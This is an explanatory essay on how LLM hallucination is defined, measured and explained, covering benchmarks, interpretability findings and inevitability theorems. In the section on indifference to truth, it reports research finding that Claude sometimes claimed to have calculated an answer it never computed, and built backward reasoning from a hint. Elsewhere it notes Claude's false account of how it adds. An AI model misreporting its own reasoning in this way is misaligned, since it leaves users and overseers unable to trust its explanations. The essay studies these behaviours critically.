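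### Testing models in small worlds

In a game or simulation, the evaluator can know the whole reference world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on small grid-based games (839 questions), chess positions (350) and records of work in a computer terminal (529).

The table gives error rates for three kinds of question. Some were about things directly visible in the input, and others were about causes and consequences, such as where a fire would spread. The "uncertain" questions tested whether a model recognised that there wasn't enough evidence to answer.

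| Model | Grid: visible | Grid: causal | Grid: uncertain | Terminal: visible | Terminal: causal | Terminal: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 1.7% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4% | 47.4% | 1.9% | 57.1% | 56.6% | 73.1% |

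The best models rarely misread what they were shown. In the grids they had most trouble with consequences, and in the terminal records with recognising what they couldn't determine. The gap between the top two rows and the others is partly due to the much larger token budget given to models with extended thinking.

The conflict policy also affected error rates. In one version of the chess test, the input included a correct diagram of the board and a line of text in which two pieces had swapped places, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. Even correct extra information can increase errors. In one of the grid games, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors when an accurate notice board described the rules (42.0%) than when there was no notice (28.4%).

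The scoring in *HalluWorld* doesn't quite match the definition. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, a definite answer should be unknown rather than false, and so not a hallucination, but *HalluWorld* counts it as one. One could defend this by reading the answer as a false claim that the evidence settles the question, but that requires a further decision about what the model has claimed.

The terminal questions are also less objective than the game questions. GPT-5.4 wrote them and rated whether each had a clear answer, although it worked from records of the actual files.

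### Can the truth set include the prompt?

A defender of the support definition can reply that these problems come from leaving out the prompt. As in the detection game, K can be a set of acceptable pairs (x, y), where x is the whole input, including any document and instructions, and y is the output. The model hallucinates if

{(x, y) : p(y | x) > 0} ⊄ K

where p(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and x ranges over the inputs under consideration.

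Judging an output by what was asked for solves much of this problem. Adding "2016" to a summary is unacceptable if the instructions limit it to the article, but acceptable if they invite helpful background. The instructions in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* differed in this way. Similarly, if a document sets the Games on Mars, "Paris" is an unacceptable answer to a question about where the document places them, but an acceptable answer to a question about the real Games.

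*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* presents a fixed set of correct answers as a special case of its scheme, in which the world never changes and judging a claim means looking it up in the set. The paper argues that such a set can't handle a claim like "The agent can see the key", whose truth may depend on whether the agent has opened a door. But if x includes a record of the agent's actions, the set can contain the claim for some records and not for others. Once an evaluator has chosen the reference world and the conflict policy, one can define

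K = {(x, y) : T(x, c) is not false for any claim c in C(y)}

The support definition then classifies every pair the same way as the reference-world definition, so it is less of a special case than it looks. The reference world is still useful because the evaluator has to explain how K was chosen, which a bare set of pairs does not require.

The translation works only if x contains everything on which the truth depends. Suppose there is a ball behind a closed door in one game and none in an otherwise identical game. The model sees the same input in both, but "There is a ball behind the door" is true in only one, so no single set of pairs can classify the sentence correctly in both games. Fixing this requires either a separate set for each state of the world or a rule that any definite answer is unacceptable when the input doesn't determine the answer.

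### Texts that mix true and false claims

The unit of judgement is still the whole output when the prompt is included. A paper on the reference-world definition could mark individual claims, but its standard for the whole output is just as strict, since one false claim makes the output a hallucination.

The paper's example is a summary of an article about a company's results. The article reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts had expected. The summary gives the revenue correctly but falsely states that it exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance. The verdict would be the same if only one of these claims were false.

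Judging whole outputs also penalises longer texts. If each claim in a text has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, a text with 100 claims has only about a 37% chance of being entirely true.

Counting claims gives more information, but the count depends on how one divides the text and is easy to manipulate. If one of five claims is false, the error rate is 20%. Adding fifteen obvious truths reduces it to 5%, although the false claim is still there. Checking claims one by one also misses half-truths. Van Deemter cites someone who boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. The claim is true, but the listener will draw a false conclusion.

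### Unknown and vague claims

Each pair is either in a set or not, but some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* gives the example of Freedonia, a fictional country in the 1933 film *Duck Soup*. A model has a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital, but still replies that its capital is Freedstadt and its population is two million. The paper labels the claim about the capital false and the claim about the population unknown, since no source gives a population. If the model had stated only the population, it would have made up a number without hallucinating.

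Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because, to keep the standard clear, they count all unverifiable content as hallucination. They concede that this includes harmless content, such as an idea for a research paper.

One could use two sets, K for acceptable pairs and F for false ones, and leave some pairs in neither. There would then be two definitions to choose from:

- Strict: the model hallucinates if it can produce a pair outside K.
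- Lenient: the model hallucinates if it can produce a pair in F.

The invented population is a hallucination only under the strict definition. That definition seems better for a summary of a medical record, because a doctor may act on an unsupported detail, but it would count almost every useful answer to a request for research ideas as a hallucination.

Vague claims are harder because it may be unclear which set they belong to. People can disagree about whether 23 degrees is warm without disagreeing about any fact. Hedges raise a similar problem. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* distinguishes "X is true" from "X is likely true", but its scheme applies to the second only if the model gives a figure, such as 70%. Even then, a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong.

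### Fiction and facts that change

Fiction causes little trouble when the prompt identifies it. If a user asks where Holmes lives in the stories, "221B Baker Street" is acceptable and "10 Downing Street" is not. If the user asks for a new story, inventing an address is part of the task. Prompts that could be about either the story or the real world are harder, because K must then include both answers or depend on a guess about what the user meant.

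Facts that change with time need one more addition. In September 2023, "Tokyo" was a correct answer to "Where were the latest Summer Olympics held?" By December 2024 it was false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. A model that always gave this answer would have started to hallucinate because the truth set changed, even though the model's support stayed the same.

Putting the date in the prompt makes K consistent again, because the 2023 and 2024 questions become different inputs. But if the training data end in 2023, the model still lacks the later news. It can avoid a false answer by looking up the Games or by saying that its information may be out of date. Under *HalluLens*, "Tokyo" is still not a hallucination in 2024, because it agrees with the training data, but it is one under a definition based on the facts when the question is asked, even if it was the best answer the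 training data supported.

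## False answers with different causes

A model that still names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is wrong because the world changed after its training. False answers can have many other causes, including the four in this table.

| Question | False answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Can people see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | "Yes" | The training data repeat a popular myth |
| Which article first described how sea otters sleep? | An article that doesn't exist | The model never learned of a suitable article and makes one up |
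| What is 36 + 59? | "85" | The model makes a mistake in the calculation |
| Which ocean contains the Java Trench? | "The Pacific Ocean" | The model fails to use what it has learned, since it answers "the Indian Ocean" under a different prompt |

All four answers lie outside the truth set, so the support definition does not distinguish between them. But a remedy for one may be useless for another. For example, a calculator would correct the sum but not the myth.

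### Myths learned from text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because they believe a myth. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. This would be expected if the models learned the myths from their training text, because a model that imitates that text better also repeats its mistakes more reliably. Lin and colleagues therefore thought that training models to do something other than imitate web text was more promising than only making them larger. Size seems to affect other errors differently. In *HALoGEN*, larger Llama models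 generally hallucinated less than smaller ones on tasks that called for an answer, such as writing biographies.

The 2021 scores don't show how current models perform, and newer scores on the same test are hard to interpret. Bang and colleagues note that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or outdated. The questions have also been public for five years, so models may have seen the answers in training. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested several models for this exposure and flagged Gemma 7B. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports signs of it, and that paraphrased or translated copies of test questions easily get past the usual filters. A model could score high by memorising the answers to these 817 questions and still repeat other myths.

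Telling a model to abstain when unsure won't stop it from confidently repeating a myth. Better training data, later corrections or a search for good sources can help, but a search may also find the myth. Simon Willison, a software developer, discusses an example from Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, in which Google's AI search usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield recommends following up by asking for the evidence for and against the claim.

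### Tracing errors to the training data

*HALoGEN* tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts from nine tasks. It split their roughly 150,000 responses into separate claims and checked each claim automatically. For some tasks, it then searched large collections of training text and sorted the false claims into three types:

- Type A: the training data contain the correct fact.
- Type B: the training data contain the false claim, or a statement that becomes false out of context.
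- Type C: the training data contain neither, and the model has over-generalised.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B. For example, the training data might include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya.

One task asked for computer programs, which often import packages of ready-made code. When a model imported a package that didn't exist, the name often appeared in the training text. This was true of 28 of the 73 non-existent packages from OLMo (38%) and 21 of the 29 from Llama-3-70B (72%). Some of these names came from files in someone's own project, and others belonged to obsolete packages or to parts of other packages. The models may well have copied them out of context rather than made them up.

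The Llama models' errors about where US senators had studied, however, were often Type A, because the training text contained the correct college.

In a third task, models had to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. OLMo made up a meeting in response to 66% of these requests, and GPT-4 never did. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably hadn't copied the stories.

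*HALoGEN* also tested whether models would supply references to support false claims, including 817 based on the wrong answers in *TruthfulQA*. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the claims, and on average 33% of the references in those responses didn't exist. Llama-3-70B supplied references for 73% of the claims, and on average 56% of those references didn't exist. *HALoGEN* didn't trace the nonexistent references to training text, but the results for packages are a reason not to assume that the models made them up from nothing.

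The tracing is only suggestive. Of the models in the package search, only OLMo had public training data, so *HALoGEN* searched other collections of web text for the remaining models. Finding a false name in the training text also doesn't prove that the text caused the error.

The remedies still differ. A program can check every package name against the official index before the user sees it, wherever the name came from. Looking up rare facts helps if the searched collection contains them. If it doesn't, *HALoGEN* suggests that getting models to express uncertainty may work better.

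### Ignorance and failure to use knowledge

Training data can contain a fact that the model never learned, so Type A doesn't distinguish ignorance from a failure to use knowledge. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every question six times. If the correct answer never appeared, they attributed the model's error to ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they treated the model as knowing the answer. They set aside the cases in between.

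They then put different text before the questions whose answers a model knew, and counted how often it answered wrongly. Finally, they tried to correct the errors by instructing the model to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". The ranges in the table cover the three models and two sets of questions.

| Text before the question | Wrong answers despite knowledge | Corrected by the instruction | Errors from ignorance corrected |
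|---|---|---|---|
| A request for accurate answers | 4.0–11.9% | 16.6–34.2% | 1.6–2.4% |
| A request in the voice of some character | 4.1–12.6% | 21.4–35.2% | 1.6–3.2% |
| A story with typing errors about a weak student taking a test | 4.2–13.9% | 16.6–28.0% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Three wrong answers to other questions | 10.6–23.5% | 9.0–51.0% | 1.2–2.8% |

The answer about the Java Trench comes from the first row. Mistral 7B gave it after a simple request for accurate answers and one worked example.

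Part of the difference between the last two columns follows from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. A model had already answered the first group correctly six times under another prompt, so almost any rewording might restore some correct answers, but it had never answered the second group correctly. The result is still useful to developers because it suggests that rewording is worth trying for the first group and almost hopeless for the second.

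Simhi and colleagues also found some evidence in the models' internal states. They trained a simple classifier on these states to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. It was right 60–70% of the time when wrong answers came before the question and about 50% in the other settings, compared with 33% for guessing.

Different models also failed on different questions. Of the questions that two models both knew the answer to and at least one got wrong, both models got only 10–36% wrong. A list of "hard questions" is therefore a poor guide to which errors a particular model could avoid.

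In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used a looser test of knowledge on two models. They reworded each question without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the correct answer, they called the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a *confabulation*. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

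But one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A model guessing independently among ten equally likely answers would have a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. Some semantic illusions may therefore be questions the model answered correctly by chance. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem, that a question classed as a confabulation may become a semantic illusion if one tries more rewordings.

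The distinction helped predict which remedies worked. Methods that rely on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations, which is still low, perhaps because the information often didn't include the missing fact.

Allowing the model to abstain had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues added a version of the instructions that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of questions on which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A question counted as uncertain if the model expressed uncertainty under even one version of the instructions, so a user would see fewer abstentions than these figures suggest.

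### Recognising a name

These tests infer what a model knows from its answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined models' internal states using sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

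Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One component in the second group was active for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the "unknown" component in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they turned up the "known" component, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

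In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Components that promote refusal are active by default, and components for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answered "Basketball" when asked for Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers strengthened the components for familiar names, it said Batkin played chess.

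The same mechanism may explain some false references. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy didn't write. The components for familiar names were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model refuse. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name but couldn't recall one of his papers.

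Making the model refuse more often in general would be a poor remedy here, because it would also suppress correct answers about famous people. The model needs either a way to test whether it can recall the particular fact or a search for the author's papers. Ferrando and colleagues found another component that is a step towards such a test. Among questions that a small Gemma model did answer, the component separated correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 73, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect test 100.

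The evidence for these mechanisms comes from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the components far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Turning up the "unknown name" components wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

How often a model makes up an answer also varies with the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about nonexistent subjects using 15 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. A relation is more linear when a simple linear formula better approximates how a model gets from the subject to the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58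 and 0.84. This may be because such a formula gives an answer for any name, even one that doesn't exist, but Lu and colleagues stress that they have no direct evidence for this.

Other errors may leave their own internal traces. *HalluSAE* (2026) matched individual components to types of error such as shifted numbers and confused names. Its detector scored 0.93 on data like that used to build it but 0.80 on other data (guessing scores 0.5), so part of what it learned was specific to the original data.

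### Wrong sums

A model can get a sum wrong even when it has all the facts it needs. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the answer while the other works out the last digit, and the model combines the results. An error in either path would make the sum wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues deliberately caused such a slip. In a calculation whose answer was 1995, they replaced the components for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with those for adding numbers that both end in 9. The answer changed to 1998, as one would expect if these components determined its last digit.

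The obvious remedy is a calculator or a short program, which applies the rule exactly. Searching documents is less useful, since few will contain the particular sum. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* makes the same point about any answer that a model has to infer instead of look up.

Asking the model to explain its method may not reveal the mistake, because the explanation can also be false. Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly, but its explanation is that it carried the 1, as taught in schools, and Anthropic found that it uses a different method.

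### Where to draw the line

Researchers disagree about which of these errors the word "hallucination" should cover. The table applies four standards to the examples at the start of the section.

| What counts as a hallucination | Great Wall myth | Invented article | Wrong sum | Java Trench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plausible falsehood of unclear origin | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
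| An error in the model's picture of the world | Yes | Depends on why the model answered | Unclear | Probably not |
| A confident error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The support definition uses the first standard. The second comes from the footnote in which Kalavasis and colleagues exclude miscalculations and falsehoods copied from training data. Many people use the word this way, but applying the second standard requires knowing where a falsehood came from. The non-existent packages seemed like typical inventions until *HALoGEN* found many of their names in training text.

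*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* uses the third standard and excludes two other kinds of error. In a planning error, the model has a correct picture of the situation but chooses a bad action. In an incentive error, the model may be uncertain but answers confidently because its training or prompt encouraged it to.

In the paper's example of a hallucination, a program tries to press a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If the program had described the page correctly and then pressed "Cancel" by mistake, it would have made a planning error.

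The paper's formula handles this difference well, because the program that pressed "Cancel" made no false claim about the page. But the formula fails to exclude incentive errors. It counts any output with a false claim, including a birthday made up by a model that training had rewarded for guessing. Excluding that answer would require looking inside the model, which the formula doesn't do. Kalavasis and colleagues' footnote conflicts with their formal definition in the same way.

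Kim and colleagues defend the fourth standard by arguing that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that presentation matters to readers. In that study, 193 people rated chatbots after trying to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. These ratings record people's impressions, and nobody checked whether the responses were true.

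Kim and colleagues' formal labels don't quite match their standard either, because each label depends on the model's responses to all versions of a question. If a model first gives a confident false answer and then says "I don't know" to a reworded version, without ever answering correctly, the false answer doesn't count as a hallucination. If it first says "I don't know" and later answers correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination, although the model never said anything false. Judging each response separately would avoid both results.

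### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject the word "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. As Müller and colleagues summarise their argument, the word suggests that the model misperceives something, when it is indifferent to truth. The paper instead borrows "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. If the fault is indifference to truth, a true answer can have it too, because the model produced it with the same indifference.

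When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but they found no sign of a calculation inside the model. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. But on an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched its explanation.

The components for known and unknown names seem to count against complete indifference to truth, since they make a model less likely to answer when it has nothing to recall. But they respond to familiarity, so they may not stop a model from repeating a popular myth. A defender of Hicks and colleagues could add that models decline to answer because developers trained them to, which requires no concern for truth.

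The argument therefore seems strongest as a criticism of training that only rewards imitating text. It is weaker as a description of every answer, because some answers depend on internal signals of what the model can recall or calculate. It would also be hard to use as a definition, since nobody can tell from a false sentence alone whether the model was indifferent to its truth.

### Confabulation and the stretched word

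Other critics want to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, whereas a confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in memory, without an intention to deceive. "Confabulation" fits an invented article better, but it fits the Great Wall myth poorly because the model is repeating something it learned.

Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that a model repeats however the question is worded. They link such errors to missing or inaccessible knowledge, but their test can't establish that link, because a model that repeated the myth under every wording would also count as confabulating. They cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

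Caulfield complains that people now use "hallucination" for any mistake, including an imperfect summary, which has made the term "nearly worthless". He would keep it for claims made up from nothing. In his AI search example, the wrong answers accurately summarised misinformation on the web, so he doesn't count them as hallucinations.

Willison agrees that people often misapply the word, but one of his examples shows how hard it is to decide when it applies. In December 2024, Google's AI summary described *Encanto 2*, a sequel that didn't exist, using details from a website of fans' ideas for films. When Willison called this a hallucination, some readers objected that the language model had only summarised the text it was given. He accepted that it wasn't a classic hallucination by the model, but argued that the whole search system had hallucinated because it made false statements about the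 world.

Researchers are also inconsistent in how they use the word. Kim and colleagues examined papers from five major conferences that had "hallucination" in the title and dealt with text, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers use the word broadly partly out of a habit they don't endorse.

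### What theorists gain by ignoring causes

Theorists can reply that their results hold for any architecture because the definition ignores causes. If the definition required a particular cause, a proof would have to consider how each kind of program works. A developer could then claim that the result doesn't apply by attributing the false outputs to an excluded cause, such as a bug.

Ignoring causes also makes individual errors easier to judge. Anyone who knows that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean can recognise "the Pacific Ocean" as a false answer without access to the model or its training data. A patient who reads the wrong dose of a medicine faces the same risk whether the model copied the number, miscalculated it or made it up.

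This advantage ends when someone wants to reduce the errors. Suppose two models give the same 100 false answers to the same questions. In the first model, 80 of the errors occur despite knowledge and 20 come from ignorance, while in the second the numbers are reversed. If a new instruction corrects 30% of the errors despite knowledge and 2% of those from ignorance, it will correct about 24 errors in the first model and about 8 in the second, a difference no one could have predicted from the original answers.

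One could detect part of the difference by adding reworded questions to the set of prompts and marking which prompts ask for the same fact. The outputs would then show that the model sometimes answers correctly. But no set of outputs can show whether a false package name came from the training text.

The theorems also cover fewer causes than the definition does. They assume that the training examples are true and that computing time is unlimited, so a developer can't use them to excuse a chatbot that repeats a myth from its training data or gets 36 + 59 wrong.

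## Whether hallucination is inevitable

At least three papers about hallucination have the word "inevitable" in the title, and each defines hallucination differently. Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the definition. Under some definitions, a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, so hallucination can be inevitable only if the model also has to do something else. Under the strictest definition, that model hallucinates on almost every question.

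### One correct output for every input

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s). The function f must be *computable*, meaning that some program calculates it and always finishes. A model learns from inputs paired with their correct outputs, and its state changes as it sees more pairs. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of these states, it gives an output other than f(s) for at least one input s.

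This definition treats omissions as hallucinations. Let K be the set of all correct pairs (s, f(s)). A model that gives one output for each input produces exactly one pair per input, so its pairs can all lie in K only if they make up all of K. The model therefore can't have validity without full breadth. Answering "I don't know" is an error whenever f(s) is something else.

The proof uses a *diagonal argument*, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we list all the models we want to consider, counting each state of training as a separate model, and list all the inputs. The two lists might begin as follows if the inputs are yes-or-no questions.

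| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Model 1 | Yes | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold. Model 2 is right about three of the questions but wrong about question 2. However long the lists are, every model is wrong about the question with its own number, so every model hallucinates. If a program can produce the list of models, a program can also compute the truth. For question 500, it runs model 500 on the question and reverses the answer.

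More training doesn't help. Xu and colleagues number the models so that model k has been trained on at most k examples. Those examples may include the answers to questions 0 to k − 1 but not the answer to question k, so we can still choose that answer to contradict the model's.

If the outputs can be any strings, the correct answer to question k can differ from every answer that models 0 to k give. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so it errs on infinitely many inputs.

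### A truth built to contradict the model

For any single model, the theorem shows only that the model would be wrong in some possible world, which depends on the model and need not resemble ours. The proof doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the capital of Australia. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it, but this doesn't follow if the facts people ask about differ from the function constructed in the proof. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless presents the theorem as showing that language models without hallucinations are "mathematically impossible".

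The version for a whole list of models is more informative, because a single truth makes every model on the list hallucinate. For example, the list can contain every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. No such model can write out all strings of n letters that use only a and b, since there are 2ⁿ of them, which is 8 for n = 3 and more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. This limit is real, but a sensible model would reply that there are too many strings to print. That reply is a hallucination only because the definition accepts no output except the full set of strings.

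Xu and colleagues don't apply their definition consistently. In their discussion, they say a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their formal definition counts a refusal as a hallucination because it differs from f(s). They also say the theorem for single models doesn't cover models with access to external knowledge. This exemption holds only if the external source reflects the truth, whatever that truth is. A model with a fixed database is a larger program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

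Kalai and colleagues reply to claims of inevitability with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never state a falsehood. This refutes the claim if abstaining doesn't count as hallucinating, but under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the program hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know".

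### Is the demand too strong?

Kalavasis and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues' definition is much stronger than their own, which makes impossibility much easier to prove. Their example is a model that must predict the next element in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Both continuations are always possible, so the elements seen so far don't determine which is correct. Under the support definition, a model only has to keep its outputs inside K, which it can eventually do for every countable collection of languages. Falsehoods become unavoidable only if the model must also have breadth and the collection doesn't allow identification.

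The objection seems right, but Kalavasis and colleagues mistakenly say that Xu and colleagues' target function comes from an uncountable collection. The target has to be computable, and the computable functions are countable because each has a finite program.

In Gold's game with labelled strings, a learner can identify the truth in any countable collection, and an input with its only correct output gives the learner at least as much information as a label. A model still can't learn every computable function, because Gold's learner needs a list of candidates that it can check one by one. No program can list exactly those programs that always finish, since a diagonal argument would use the list to construct another program that always finishes but isn't on it. The obstacle in Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore a limit on computation, whereas the obstacle in the trade-off theorem is that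 true examples never refute a guess that is too large.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues allow each input to have a set of acceptable outputs, which is more realistic than a single correct one. They first prove that there is one assignment of acceptable outputs for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs, an even more negative result than Xu and colleagues'. This assignment must make "I don't know" unacceptable for infinitely many inputs, since otherwise a model that always said it would err on only finitely many.

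They then prove that the probability of an error can still be as small as we like, whatever the acceptable outputs are. This requires two conditions:

- The training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive later, and every training output is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

To calculate in advance how many examples are enough, one also needs to know something about how quickly long inputs become rare.

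The proof uses a program that memorises its training data. If it has seen an input before, it repeats the output it was given, and otherwise it returns an empty string. Suppose users ask 1,000 different questions, all equally often. After 5,000 random training examples, a given question is missing with a probability of

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67%

so the program fails on about 0.67% of the questions it receives. After 10,000 examples, this falls to about 0.0045%. The program still fails on the infinitely many inputs that nobody ever sends, unless an empty string happens to be acceptable. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

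The amount of data required can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten characters and 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, and they show that under this condition no method needs much less data than memorisation in the worst case. They don't recommend memorisation, and they expect real language to have enough structure for less data to be enough.

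They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not the diagonal argument. This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, because "enough data" may be more than anyone could collect. If half of the training examples contain a question that appears only once, about half of future questions will be new, and the memorising program will fail on them.

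### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that errors can become rare if future inputs resemble the training data. But Xu denies that we can count on this resemblance, because an intelligent system has to deal with new situations and tasks that nobody specified in advance. Past patterns can fail to hold, as they did for Bertrand Russell's turkey, which was fed at the same time every day and expected to be fed on the day of its slaughter.

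The paper distinguishes three sources of error:

- The world has changed, as when someone says that the capital of China is Chang'an. This is outdated knowledge and not a hallucination.
- The model contradicts something in its training data. This is a hallucination, but developers can in principle correct it, because the training data are finite.
- The model generalises wrongly to a case that its training data don't cover. This is also a hallucination, and the paper calls it inevitable.

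Bowen Xu therefore rejects the definition used by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, under which every error is a hallucination. Bowen Xu also objects that their result about infinitely many errors needs infinitely many inputs, whereas real inputs have a limited length. A third objection is that most questions have more than one acceptable answer, and that "I don't know" is not simply wrong.

A system could avoid false generalisation by abstaining whenever a case is new, but Bowen Xu thinks it would lose too much by doing so. A system that had learned "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" would have to say "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. Adding a second model to detect errors wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would also have to generalise to new cases.

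No finite amount of past data can guarantee that every generalisation will be correct, and the argument is persuasive on this point. But it doesn't follow that a model must make an error, since it could generalise and happen to be right each time. "Inevitable" here means that we can't rule errors out in advance, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests.

The claim that hallucination is inevitable is also in tension with the paper's own objection about finite inputs. If there are finitely many inputs, a complete table of correct answers is possible in principle, and a model that used it would not need to generalise. The model could still make errors when the world changed, but under the paper's classification those wouldn't be hallucinations. The inevitability therefore depends on such a table being impossible to collect in practice.

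### What an abstaining system can answer

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies how many yes-or-no questions a system can answer correctly if it may abstain but must never be wrong. A hallucination is defined as a wrong "yes" or "no", so a system that always abstains never hallucinates, but it also gives no correct answers.

A standard example from the theory of computation shows where the limit comes from. It involves programs that read a text and then print "yes", print "no" or run forever. For each program, we ask a system whether the program prints "yes" when it reads its own code. The system must always respond. It should answer "yes" if the program prints "yes" and "no" if the program prints "no", but it may abstain if the program runs forever.

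No computable system can do this. If one existed, we could write a program D that reads any program's code and asks the system about that program. D prints "no" if the system answers "yes", and prints "yes" if the system answers "no" or abstains. D can also read its own code. If the system answers "yes" about D, D prints "no", so the system is wrong. If the system answers "no" or abstains, D prints "yes", so the system should have answered "yes".

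The programs that print "yes" and those that print "no" are *computably inseparable*, meaning that no computable set contains all of the first group and none of the second. Imamura proves that a computable system can't answer every question about both sides of such a pair without error. This result applies to mathematics because, for any consistent set of axioms covered by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the statements that can be proved from the axioms and those that can be refuted form such a pair.

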